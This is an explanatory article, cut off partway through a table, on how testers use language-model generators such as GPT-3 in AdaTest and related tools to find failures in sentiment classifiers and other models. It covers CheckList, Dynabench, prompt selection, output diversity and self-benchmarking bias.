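# Human-in-the-loop behavioural testing of language models: how people steer model-generated tests to find bugs

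## What a behavioural test is, and why testers began to use language models

In behavioural testing, a tester gives a language model chosen inputs and compares its outputs with what they ought to be. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process or produce language. The tester needs no access to the model's code or training data. Software engineers call this black-box testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to models that process language. In the human-in-the-loop form, a second language model writes candidate tests in bulk, and the tester throws out the wrong ones, sorts the rest by topic and decides where to search next. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool for working this way, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (NLP stands for natural language processing). Most of the models they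 tested did one narrow job, such as deciding whether a customer's comment is favourable.

### An input and an expectation

A behavioural test pairs an input with an expectation about what the model should or should not output. The model under test is called the target model. A sentiment classifier is a convenient target because its output is simple. It labels a piece of text as positive, negative or neutral, usually with a probability attached.

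The simplest expectation specifies the required output. Given "This is so great!!", the classifier must return "positive". Often a tester can't be that exact. "It's not bad" could reasonably count as positive or neutral, so a sensible expectation only forbids "negative". Requiring "positive" would mark a defensible answer as an error. A test is valid only when its expectation is right, and only a valid test that the target model does not pass counts as a failure (many sources say "bug").

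Some expectations compare two outputs and need no correct label. If a tester rewords an input without changing its meaning, the label should stay the same. Adding a full stop to "good" should not change the label, nor should replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet asking an airline to fly there. When the label does change, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the test alone doesn't show which. Ribeiro, Wu and their co-authors counted such a failure only when the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, which excluded label changes caused by tiny shifts in probability.

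An expectation can also state a property that the output must have. Suppose a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline. The new text should not score as more positive than the old one, even though nobody can say exactly how negative its score should be. Properties matter far more when a model writes free text, because there are many right answers. In *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Lundberg gives the example of an email assistant that runs on ChatGPT. If the user asks for a more concise draft, the result must be shorter, which a program can check by counting characters. It must also keep the important information, which a person or a language model has to check by reading the draft.

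### What an average score hides

Researchers more commonly compare models on a benchmark. *Dynatask* (2022) describes how the research community adopts a high-quality dataset for a task and runs various models on it to see which does best. The result is usually one number, such as the share of examples that a model labels correctly. That number is useful for ranking models but less useful for finding their faults, because the benchmark examples tend to come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks, and because an average does not show where the errors lie.

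Negation shows the difference. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested two research models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained further on sentences from film reviews. About 18% of the benchmark's sentences contained some negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. The researchers also ran short sentences in which the label depends on the negation and little else. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from the praise ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"), the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. A film review usually contains many other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often label it correctly while mishandling the negation. Some of the gap between the benchmark and test results may also come from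 the change of subject from films to airlines.

Commercial products did no better. The late-2019 versions of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's sentiment services failed 100%, 90.4% and 100%, respectively, of the test sentences saying that something was expected to be awful but wasn't.

Testers wrote these sentences deliberately, and nobody measured how often customers write anything like them, so a 100% failure rate on one group of tests does not mean that customers saw errors all the time. Passing a test also proves little. The same three services correctly returned "neutral" for simple statements of identity such as "I am a black woman", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only "that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Later testing of Microsoft's service showed that this caution was justified. Lundberg recommends using benchmarks and behavioural tests together, and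 on this evidence that seems right.

### CheckList and Dynabench

The method behind those negation results is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and their co-authors published as a procedure and a software tool. It gives the tester a grid. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks call for:

- vocabulary, and synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typos, and the handling of names
- fairness
- the order of events in time
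- negation
- pronouns, and who did what to whom
- simple logic

The grid's columns are three types of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should shift it in a known direction. The tester tries to write tests for each cell.

To fill a cell quickly, the tester writes a template such as "I NEGATION VERB the THING" and a list of words for each slot. The software then produces every combination, so three lists of ten words make a thousand sentences. A language model already had a small part in this. The tester could blank out a word, as in "I really ___ the flight", and RoBERTa would offer fill-ins such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorted into positive and negative lists. It supplied single words; the idea for the test and the sentence around the gap still came from a person. (A "test" in CheckList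 means the whole batch of cases from one template, whereas in AdaTest it means a single input with its expectation, so counts of tests from the two methods can't be set side by side.)

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested CheckList with 18 participants from industry and universities, all with at least intermediate experience in language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Six got no guidance, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list and the template tools. The participants rated the severity of what they found from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a bug worth investigating and fixing.

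| Average per tester | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Testers with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Most of the gain appears in the middle column, where a list of things to think about, with no new software, raised the count of serious bugs from 2.2 to 5.5. Adding templates gave each test about forty times as many cases but raised the count by less than one bug, a difference well within the spread among so few testers. Testers seem to have lacked ideas about where to look more than they lacked sentences. However, the researchers also saw some testers without templates pick the right subject, such as negation, but miss the bug because they had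 tried too few phrasings.

The researchers also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which had already been through many cycles of customer complaints and fixes. The team came up with roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Their ideas included hashtags with the words run together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). They found many bugs they had not known about and said they would adopt the method. This is encouraging but not a controlled result. The lead author worked at Microsoft Research, his group helped the team write the tests, and there was no comparison session without CheckList.

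Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, instead used a crowd. On the Dynabench website, a person types an example, immediately sees a live model's answer, and tries to make the model answer wrongly. Other people then check that the writer labelled the example correctly. The researchers were much more interested in the worst case than the average one because they thought a model in a critical system should be able to handle the worst case.

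For the sentiment task, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until the model got it wrong. The editors generally made substantial changes, and their sentences were more varied in language than those written from scratch.

Over three rounds, the sentiment task collected 19,975 examples from crowdworkers, and 35.0% of them exposed errors that a second person confirmed. In the other three tasks, the share ranged from 33.2% to 43.9%. Most examples therefore produced no confirmed error, and finding errors gets harder as models improve. In the later rounds of an earlier project on the same principle, crowdworkers fooled the model less than one time in ten. Examples from that project cost about $1.00 each, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets on the same kind of task. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to keep rising,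 but argued that each example would be worth it because a benchmark of this kind might last longer.

### The bottleneck, measured

CheckList organises the search for bugs and Dynabench spreads it over many people, but in both, somebody must still imagine each bug and write it out. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) measured this work in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*. They had five people write CheckList templates for an offensive-content detector inside Microsoft. An hour's work produced five to seven templates, covering one or two capabilities. A full set of 18 to 25 templates took a tester between half a working day and two days.

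The results also depended heavily on who wrote the test cases. All five testers worked from the same written guidelines, but the same detector failed 20% of one person's cases and 38% of another's. Differences in coverage explain some of this gap, since at least one tester skipped a whole category. Still, a team that hired only one tester could have judged the same detector quite differently depending on whom it chose.

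The testers said that starting from scratch was the hard part. They had to think up the vocabulary, combine it into templates, and guess which templates would expose bugs, all without seeing the model's answers as they worked. Bhatt and colleagues therefore suggested that a program might draft templates from a few examples and leave the checking to people, who generally find it easier to verify something than to produce it.

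### Why automatic attacks found only narrow bugs

Researchers had already built programs that look for failures by altering existing text, with no person writing the inputs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts these programs into those that paraphrase a sentence, those that swap words for synonyms, and those that misspell words on purpose. Other programs swap one person's name for another.

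One of the paraphrase attacks shows both the appeal of the idea and its limit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, translated a sentence into other languages and back, which yields a crop of rewordings. For each rewording x′ of a sentence x, their program computed a score for how well the meaning had survived:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

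Here P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation models give to x′ as a paraphrase of x, and P(x | x) is the probability they give to the original sentence. The division is needed because each paraphrase tends to get a lower probability when a sentence has many good ones, so the raw probabilities for two different sentences aren't comparable. The program discarded rewordings whose score fell below a threshold, ran the rest through the target model and kept any that changed its answer. It then looked for general rules behind the changes. In a classifier of film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of the correct labels to incorrect ones, and replacing "is" with "was" did so for 4%.

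All of this relies on one expectation, fixed in advance, that inputs with the same meaning should produce the same output. The program can therefore run unattended, but it finds only one kind of bug. A classifier that wrongly returns "negative" for "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" will pass if it also returns "negative" for every paraphrase. The program also can't test a new subject, such as immigration, unless someone supplies sentences about it. In a 2022 post on AdaTest, Microsoft wrote that testers had to choose between methods that depend on people, which can test any behaviour but cover little ground, and automatic methods, which cover a lot of ground but only in very restricted scenarios.

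The automatic rewordings weren't reliable enough to use without checking either. When 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing reviewed 20 of the rules for the film-review classifier, they judged that an average of about 17 preserved the meaning. For a model that answers questions about pictures, they accepted fewer than 9 of 20.

The same study also contains the best early evidence for splitting the work between person and machine. The researchers took 100 film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly and gave each to three crowdworkers, who had up to ten attempts at a rewording that would change the label without changing the meaning. The workers succeeded in about 25% of cases, and the program on its own in 26%. When workers instead picked the best of the program's top five suggestions, success rose to 33%. The picture-question task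 showed the same pattern, with higher success rates. The gap was wider for the 26 experts, whose own rules overturned 3.3% of the film-review classifier's correct labels, while the machine-made rules they accepted overturned 10.9%. They took an average of 12.9 minutes to write rules and 5.4 minutes to judge the program's. The comparison with the experts favoured the program, which was built to find exactly the kind of rule they had to invent, but people still found more of the classifier's errors by judging the program's suggestions than by writing their own.

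### The generator proposes and the tester judges

Large language models could draft tests on new subjects, which paraphrase programs could not. Ribeiro and Lundberg used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives, to draft tests, and left the decisions to the tester. GPT-3 writes new tests similar to a few existing ones, the target model runs on them, and the tester reviews those that seem most likely to be failures. In their user study, experts found about five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList.

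In 2020, the commercial services had passed CheckList's tests of identity statements. Ribeiro and Lundberg later gave those sentences to GPT-3, and a single round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's service labelled negative. They tested negation in a similar way, starting with "I have never been happier", which a commercial model labelled correctly, and arriving at "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town", which came out as negative. Anyone can see that this is a bug, but it is much harder to think of the sentence beforehand, and the failure appears only in quite specific phrasings.

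A tester is still needed because GPT-3's suggestions are often wrong about what the target model should do. One suggested test required the target model, a classifier, not to label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative. The sentence is negative, so the classifier's answer was correct and the test was invalid. A tester notices this in a second or two, but without that check the correct answer would be counted as a failure.

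This kind of testing therefore involves two roles for models. The generator writes the candidate tests, and the target model is the one whose failures the tester wants to find. In the sentiment example, GPT-3 was the generator and Microsoft's classifier was the target, but one model can fill both roles. In Lundberg's email example, ChatGPT produced the assistant's answers and also wrote new emails designed to make the assistant fail. When asked to shorten a draft without losing anything important, the assistant failed on 8.3% of the original emails and 23.5% of the new ones. The batches were small, and Lundberg does not claim that ChatGPT had found a real pattern.

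## How a language model generates candidate tests from examples

By 2022, large language models were already good at extending a list with plausible new items, and Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest on this ability. A tester therefore only has to supply a few example tests, without describing the bug. These examples mostly determine which tests the model generates, and much of the tool consists of rules for choosing them.

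### One round of the testing loop

The tester works on one topic at a time, such as negation or statements about identity. A round goes as follows.

1. The tester opens a topic that holds a few tests. The target model may pass all of them. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of expert testers, every task began with four passing tests.
2. AdaTest picks some of the topic's tests, seven by default, and writes them one under another. This text is the prompt.
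3. GPT-3 continues the list. AdaTest samples many separate continuations, typically 25 to 150, and takes one new test from each.
4. The target model runs on every new test, and AdaTest gives each test a failure score, which is higher the closer the target comes to failing or the more clearly it fails.
5. AdaTest sorts the new tests by that score, and the tester reads only the top few.
6. The tester accepts the tests that are valid, score highly and belong to the topic. They join the topic and can appear in the next prompt.

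The failure score can be pass or fail, but a graded score is more useful. If a classifier must not label "I am an Asian man" as negative, the score can be the probability it assigns to "negative". A sentence that scores 0.45 may pass, but it is a better starting point for generating new tests than one that scores 0.02.

Ribeiro and Lundberg tried opening the prompt with a sentence of instructions but found that the barest notation worked best. When all the tests in the prompt forbid the same output, AdaTest omits that expectation and gives GPT-3 only a list of quoted sentences, one per line. Seven examples were enough to steer GPT-3. Too many would have made the new tests less varied by setting a strong pattern. AdaTest also takes only one test from each continuation, because GPT-3's longer lists tended to converge on one subject.

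When a topic has no tests yet, AdaTest builds the prompt from tests in neighbouring topics instead. It writes the name of each test's topic above the test and ends the prompt with the empty topic's name, so that GPT-3 continues with a test for that topic.

### Which tests go into the prompt

A topic soon holds more than seven tests. AdaTest computes a weight for each test, puts the heaviest one in the prompt, recomputes the weights and repeats until the prompt is full. The weight depends on five things:

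- *Failure score.* Apart from topic membership, this counts most, because examples that the target fails tend to produce more failures.
- *Topic membership.* AdaTest penalises tests from other topics so heavily that they appear only when the current topic is empty or nearly so. It also penalises tests in subtopics, since the tester has already explored that ground.
- *Noise.* AdaTest adds one standard deviation of random Gaussian noise to the scores, so that tests with nearly equal scores take turns.
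- *Skipping.* Each test has a 25% chance of a penalty that passes it over. Otherwise one very strong early failure could take the top place in every prompt.
- *Similarity.* AdaTest penalises a test for resembling one that it has already chosen. A small language model, RoBERTa-base, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the sentences are much alike.

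Ribeiro and Lundberg multiply these factors together but describe the penalties only in words. With the simplest form of the similarity penalty, the weight of a test t, when AdaTest has already chosen the set C, is

w(t) = (f(t) + ε) × m(t) × k(t) × (1 − max sim(t, c) for c in C)

Here f is the failure score and ε is the noise. The factor m is 1 for a test directly in the topic and far smaller for any other test. The factor k is 1 unless AdaTest skips the test.

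In this invented example, a topic holds five tests, all of which forbid "positive", and the prompt has room for three of them.

| Test | Failure score | After noise | Weight, first pick | Weight, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody would call this room clean." | 0.95 | 1.00 | skipped | skipped |
| "I can't say the soup was great." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| "I can't say the bread was great." | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | chosen |
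| "We hoped for a lovely evening and didn't get one." | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| "The staff weren't kind." | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The bread sentence is chosen first. The soup sentence is almost identical to it (similarity 0.9), so its weight falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08. The sentence about the evening has a similarity of 0.4 and comes second, with a weight of 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. The staff sentence has a similarity of 0.5 and takes the last place with a weight of 0.15, although the target passes it easily. The two tests with the highest failure scores are both left out, one by chance and the other because it would have added little.

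AdaTest then reverses the order, so the staff sentence comes first in the prompt and the bread sentence last. Language models of that generation gave more weight to examples near the end of a prompt, so the strongest example goes there. For more variety, AdaTest repeats the selection with new random draws to make several prompts, then divides the continuations among them. With five prompts, a request for 100 suggestions would take 20 continuations from each. AdaTest uses as many prompts as it can without increasing the computation by more than 50%.

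### Climbing from a passing test to a failure

Because accepted tests feed the next prompt, and the ones that come closest to failing feed it most, the suggestions move toward failure over several rounds. Ribeiro and Lundberg call this hill climbing. One tester in their study was looking for negated praise that Microsoft's sentiment classifier would label positive, and accepted these four suggestions in turn:

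| Accepted test | Classifier's confidence in "positive" | What is new in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 | Starting point, a plain complaint |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 | The negation moves to the verb, and a dish appears |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.6 | Another dish, and "any" has gone |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 | Another dish, with "very" added |

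The first sentence exposes no failure. The second is measurably closer to a confident error, which a pass-or-fail score might have hidden. After that, the wording hardly changes, but the classifier becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. According to Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, testers who can't find any failures themselves can start from passing tests in this way and end up with a large set of failures.

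The method suits bugs that depend on small details of wording. The same classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but returned "neutral" for "I really like this place". A generator that produces dozens of variations may well produce the one that the classifier gets wrong. However, the climb above is a single example that the researchers picked, and they don't report how often a run of suggestions stalls.

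Hill climbing also tends to keep the search on one subject. The tester's main remedy is to start a new topic when a suggestion raises a different subject. Ribeiro and Lundberg started with a few sentences about identity and branched into immigration, homelessness, illness and disability. They found that the classifier confidently labelled "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing" as negative.

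In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared a search that looks only for failures with one that also looks for variety. Their earlier tool, STELLAR, which runs without a human tester, concentrated on the regions with the most failures and so exposed only a narrow set of faults. The new version keeps an archive of the failures it has found, gives new tests a higher score for being far from everything in the archive, and periodically replaces tests that didn't fail. The researchers ran more than a million tests on five systems, including assistants for in-car navigation. On all five, the diversified search found fewer failures than the original search but covered more types of failure.

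### The comparison with Monte Carlo sampling

Ribeiro and Lundberg describe their loop as "similar in spirit" to Markov chain Monte Carlo, with the generator proposing samples and the tester accepting or rejecting them. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. In the version that W. K. Hastings published in 1970, the procedure stands at a point x, proposes another point x′, and moves there with probability

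α = min(1, [π(x′) q(x | x′)] / [π(x) q(x′ | x)])

Here π(x) is the probability of x under the distribution of interest, and q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. If the procedure rejects the move, it stays at x and counts x again. Under mild conditions, it visits each point in proportion to π over a long run.

In both procedures, proposals start from what has already been accepted, and each is then checked separately. A mediocre generator is therefore good enough, because bad proposals waste time but don't enter the result. Both procedures also search mostly where the values are high.

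The difference is in the q terms, which correct for proposals that come up too often. Suppose GPT-3 proposes phrasing A nine times as often as phrasing B, whatever the prompt, and the two are equally good tests. Hastings's rule accepts every move from A to B but only one in nine from B to A (0.1/0.9), so in the long run the two phrasings are equally common. A tester who accepts every valid failure ends up with nine of A for each B, so the collection reflects the phrasings GPT-3 tends to propose as much as the target model's faults.

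The loop also has no fixed target distribution π, because testers apply their own judgement, which may shift during a session, and see only the suggestions that AdaTest ranks highest. AdaTest is also designed to stay close to its seed tests, whereas the influence of the starting point gradually fades in Hastings's procedure.

Accepted tests are therefore not a random sample. If a tester accepts 50 tests and the target fails 40, the 80% doesn't estimate how often the target errs on that topic. Estimating that would take sentences chosen without looking at the target's answers, such as a random batch of customer comments. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In one session, Ribeiro and Lundberg scored Microsoft's and Google's classifiers side by side but searched only against Microsoft's, and Microsoft's tended to fail more of the suggested tests. Because the search was built to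 find failures in Microsoft's classifier, this doesn't show that Google's was better.

### Invalid tests, near-duplicates and broad topics

Sorting by failure score brings GPT-3's invalid tests to the top of the list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 suggestions are valid and that the target model gives the right answer 90% of the time. It fails 9 of the valid tests. It also appears to fail 9 of the 10 invalid tests, because they count the right answer as a failure. Invalid tests therefore produce half of the apparent failures, though they make up only a tenth of the suggestions. If the target were right 98% of the time, there would be about 2 real failures and 10 false ones. The list therefore becomes less reliable as target models improve, unless the generator improves too.

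In Ribeiro and Lundberg's screenshot, the suggestion directly below a good test also scores highly but is invalid. GPT-3 only has to produce enough valid tests among the top-scoring suggestions to make reading them worthwhile, and Ribeiro and Lundberg don't expect it to be accurate.

The loop produces near-duplicates because each accepted failure enters the prompt and GPT-3 generates similar tests, which usually fail too. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's example of the loop, one topic contains both "I am a racial minority" and "I am part of a racial minority". The similarity penalty keeps such pairs from filling a prompt, but it does not stop a tester from accepting both. For the study of expert testers, the researchers removed near-duplicates before counting failures.

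A topic can also be too broad. GPT-3 wrote better tests when the topic was narrow. At the top level of a collection, AdaTest looks for tests that fit none of the existing topics, and Ribeiro and Lundberg warn that few of these suggestions may be usable. For high-level ideas, they found it more effective to have GPT-3 first suggest names for new topics, in the same way as it suggests tests, and then write tests for each topic.

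### Instructions in place of lists

The GPT-3 models in these experiments, Davinci and Curie, worked by continuing text. Developers now usually train a model further to follow instructions, using example answers and ratings or automatic checks of its outputs. This further training is called post-training, and a model without it is called a base model.

If the generator follows instructions, testers can state what they want. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, added free-form requests to AdaTest partly because testers couldn't tell what the generator treated as similar. For example, seven sentences about soup and service might be a list about restaurants, negation or disappointment, and the tester finds out which only from the suggestions. An instruction such as "Write sentences about friendship" makes the intended topic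 clearer.

Such instructions can be detailed. Sorokin and colleagues' tool instructs the generator to act as a driver speaking to an in-car assistant and to write a request of at most 12 words that sounds human and has a given list of features. For example, the features bar, Italian, rating of 4, polite and no spelling mistakes produced "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The program then changes one or two features and prompts the generator again. The tool also looks up existing requests with similar features and adds them to the instruction as examples.

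GPT-3 wrote more varied tests when it wrote them one at a time, but at least this one of AdaTest's rules seems to have reversed. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model trained to follow instructions, write emails and school maths problems, and measured the average similarity between items, where lower means more varied. Similarity was 0.574 for emails and 0.427 for maths with separate requests, but 0.363 and 0.347 when the researchers asked for several different items in one response. A likely reason is that such a model can follow the instruction to make items different when the earlier ones are in its context, whereas separate requests tend to produce the same answer each time. Changing the examples between requests, which is close to what AdaTest does, made the emails more varied than separate requests alone did (0.511) but the maths problems less varied (0.463).

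### How varied model-written text is today

Models that follow instructions are easier to direct, but their output is usually more uniform. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote more varied text than the instruction-following version on three of four tasks. In one of those three, each version wrote 500 messages for 20 online discussion groups. The instruction-following version wrote nothing for at least six groups, while the base version missed only one. In the fourth task, the base version copied phrases from its examples. The base version's items were also generally of lower quality, so a tester would have to discard more of them.

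*EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared film reviews by people with reviews that the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote without being given examples. The model reused a small set of openings, and the share of new ones dropped quickly as it wrote more. A classifier trained on real reviews labelled the model's reviews almost perfectly but was less accurate on real ones. Many of the model's reviews were plainly positive or plainly negative, whereas people often mix praise and complaint. Such reviews would reveal few bugs in a sentiment classifier, because the classifier handles them easily.

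Duplicates have also become harder to spot. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the versions of Olmo 3 7B released from each stage of its training, sampling 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The two fully post-trained versions kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. On average, 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones for the base model and about 1.8 after post-training. The wording stayed as varied or became more so. A filter that compares words would therefore let through many tests that check the same thing, so AdaTest's use of embeddings looks like the better choice.

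Some of that loss is harmless, because post-training also removes wrong answers, which differ from one another in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

More capable models don't reliably produce more varied output. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite responded to the prompt "write a story" 20,000 times, and half of the stories contained a lighthouse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested models on five tasks whose problems have several correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always found a correct solution within eight attempts on every task, but much weaker models from the Qwen2.5 family found a wider range of correct solutions. A team that picks its generator by general ability may therefore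 get less varied tests.

Researchers dispute how severe the problem is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a 2025 claim that many different models converge on similar answers to the same open-ended prompt. The earlier researchers had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because both answered the same prompt. Their data still showed some convergence, since pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs that expressed different ideas.

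They asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that asking for several items at once produces more variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity, whereas Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot fix low diversity alone. These findings are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and tried only switching off the model's written reasoning, which did not restore diversity. This evidence suggests that a tester would get more varied tests by changing the examples or the request every round. None of these experiments included a tester, so the results cover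 only what the model writes before anyone steers it.

### Blind spots that the generator shares with the target

A generator can write varied, valid tests and still miss a fault if it has the same weakness as the target model. This is most likely when one model fills both roles. The best evidence comes from research in which models wrote benchmarks and were then tested on them.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write 200 texts in each of several less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, and had all three translate every text. They compared each model's rank on its own texts with its average rank on the other two models' texts. The table shows how many places higher models ranked on their own texts, out of a possible two, averaged over four languages translated into English.

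| | Model wrote the texts; separate program scored the translations | Model wrote the texts and scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.124 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.239 | 0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.093 | 0.550 |

All three models did better on their own texts, and better still when they also did the scoring. This is partly because each model's texts were similar to one another even when the topics differed. Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive in 22.3% of cases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply translations too, which suggests that they avoided sentences they couldn't translate. The researchers chose languages in which the models were weak, because in widely used languages all three scored too well for any advantage to show. The effect may be much smaller for English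 tests.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tried to separate the causes, using seven models that wrote maths and general-knowledge questions. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, and found that this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths questions than on questions by people. For general knowledge the difference was 0.058. They then estimated three contributions:

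- Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the advantage in maths and 80% in general knowledge. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to make it again when it takes the test.
- The choice of subject accounted for 18% and 11%.
- The style of writing accounted for 15% and 9%.

The percentages are rough. Yuan and colleagues measured each cause separately, and the three effects add up to more than the total. They also used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of human annotators for some of the work.

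Even so, steered testing should remove much of the largest contribution to the problem, which comes from wrong answer keys. A wrong answer key makes a test invalid, and checking validity is the tester's job. This check doesn't help with subjects that the generator avoids, because testers can't check tests that it never writes. AdaTest counters this avoidance by favouring tests that the target fails, but it can only choose among the tests that the generator writes.

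The tester can add missing subjects by hand or use more than one generator. Yuan and colleagues had their models pool ideas for subjects, reword one another's questions and check one another's answers, then gave less weight to the models that seemed most biased. The resulting scores' correlation with those from a good human-made benchmark rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and models' advantage on their own questions fell almost to zero.

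## How testers direct the search with requests, templates and personas

Rastogi and colleagues added free-form requests to AdaTest in a redesign called AdaTest++. They found the original tool's notion of similarity opaque and objected that the tool depends on the tester's ingenuity at the start, then takes control of the search. Writing the first tests for a new topic can also be slow.

AdaTest++ lets testers type requests in plain English, such as one for sentences that "speak about immigration in a positive light". Requests give testers more control, but testers need some idea of what to ask for. They can still use the older method of generating similar tests. AdaTest++ also keeps the tree of topics visible and lets testers label an answer "Not sure" as well as pass or fail.

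### From a surprise to a hypothesis

Rastogi and colleagues drew on research into sensemaking, the process by which analysts turn scattered evidence into an explanation, to understand where such ideas come from. Sensemaking has two loops. In the foraging loop, a tester probes the target model for failures. In the sensemaking loop, the tester uses the results to revise their picture of how the model behaves, then uses that picture to choose where to probe next.

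Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, worked out a version for people who study AI models, with four stages called surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. They then watched 10 data scientists use a tool designed around the stages to choose an image-captioning model, and found that the stages matched how the participants thought. One of the practitioners who later tried AdaTest++ went through most of the stages while testing a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3:

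- *Surprise.* While looking for other errors, the tester noticed that the bot sometimes answered a question by restating it.
- *Schemas.* A schema is a meaningful grouping of tests. The tester opened a new topic for restated questions and moved the surprising test into it. Other topics collected cases where the bot talked about itself or got arithmetic wrong.
- *Hypotheses.* The tester suspected that the bot might invent proofs of familiar facts. To check, the tester asked the generator for questions beginning "Please show me proof that", once with true statements to complete them and once with false ones. In the same study, the bot responded to a request for proof that the earth is round by claiming that the evidence came from "ancient myths and legends".
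- *Assessment.* The tester would now decide what the findings mean for the bot as a whole, for instance whether it is fit to release. Rastogi and colleagues did not ask for this, so their study has no evidence on whether AdaTest++ helps with it.

Real sessions are less orderly than the list. This tester confirmed by luck that the model tended to restate questions, when suggestions for a different topic contained more cases of it. Other testers, who began with a ready-made set of topics, skipped the surprise stage and started with schemas.

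### Five templates from six specialists

Before testing the tool with practitioners, Rastogi and colleagues gave a prototype to six researchers who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. In sessions of about an hour, each researcher watched a demonstration, then spent 20 minutes looking for failures in a sentiment classifier from scratch and another 20 minutes building on failures that Rastogi's team had already found. They thought aloud as they worked. Three tested the classifier as a general-purpose product, and the other three tested it as a tool for analysing employee reviews.

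The specialists often started from what they already knew. One remembered research showing that models handle negation badly. Another asked for clearly positive or negative statements, got no failures, and changed the request to "slightly positive". Those testing the tool for employee reviews asked for sentences typical of such reviews.

Specialists also started from failures and guessed at the cause. After the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one specialist suspected that it would misread any sentence with good news in the first half and bad news in the second. Another suspected something similar after the classifier got "They give their best effort, but they are always late" wrong.

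Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five templates, which testers pick from a menu and edit. The requests in the table come from the specialists' sessions and the later study of practitioners.

| Template | Request | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test that is [style] and refers to [feature] | "Write a sentence that is recent news about female priests" | Exploring a subject in a chosen tone |
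| Write a test using the phrase [phrase] that is [style], such as [example] | "Write a sentence using the phrase 'religious people' that shows bias against Mormons" | Following up particular wording |
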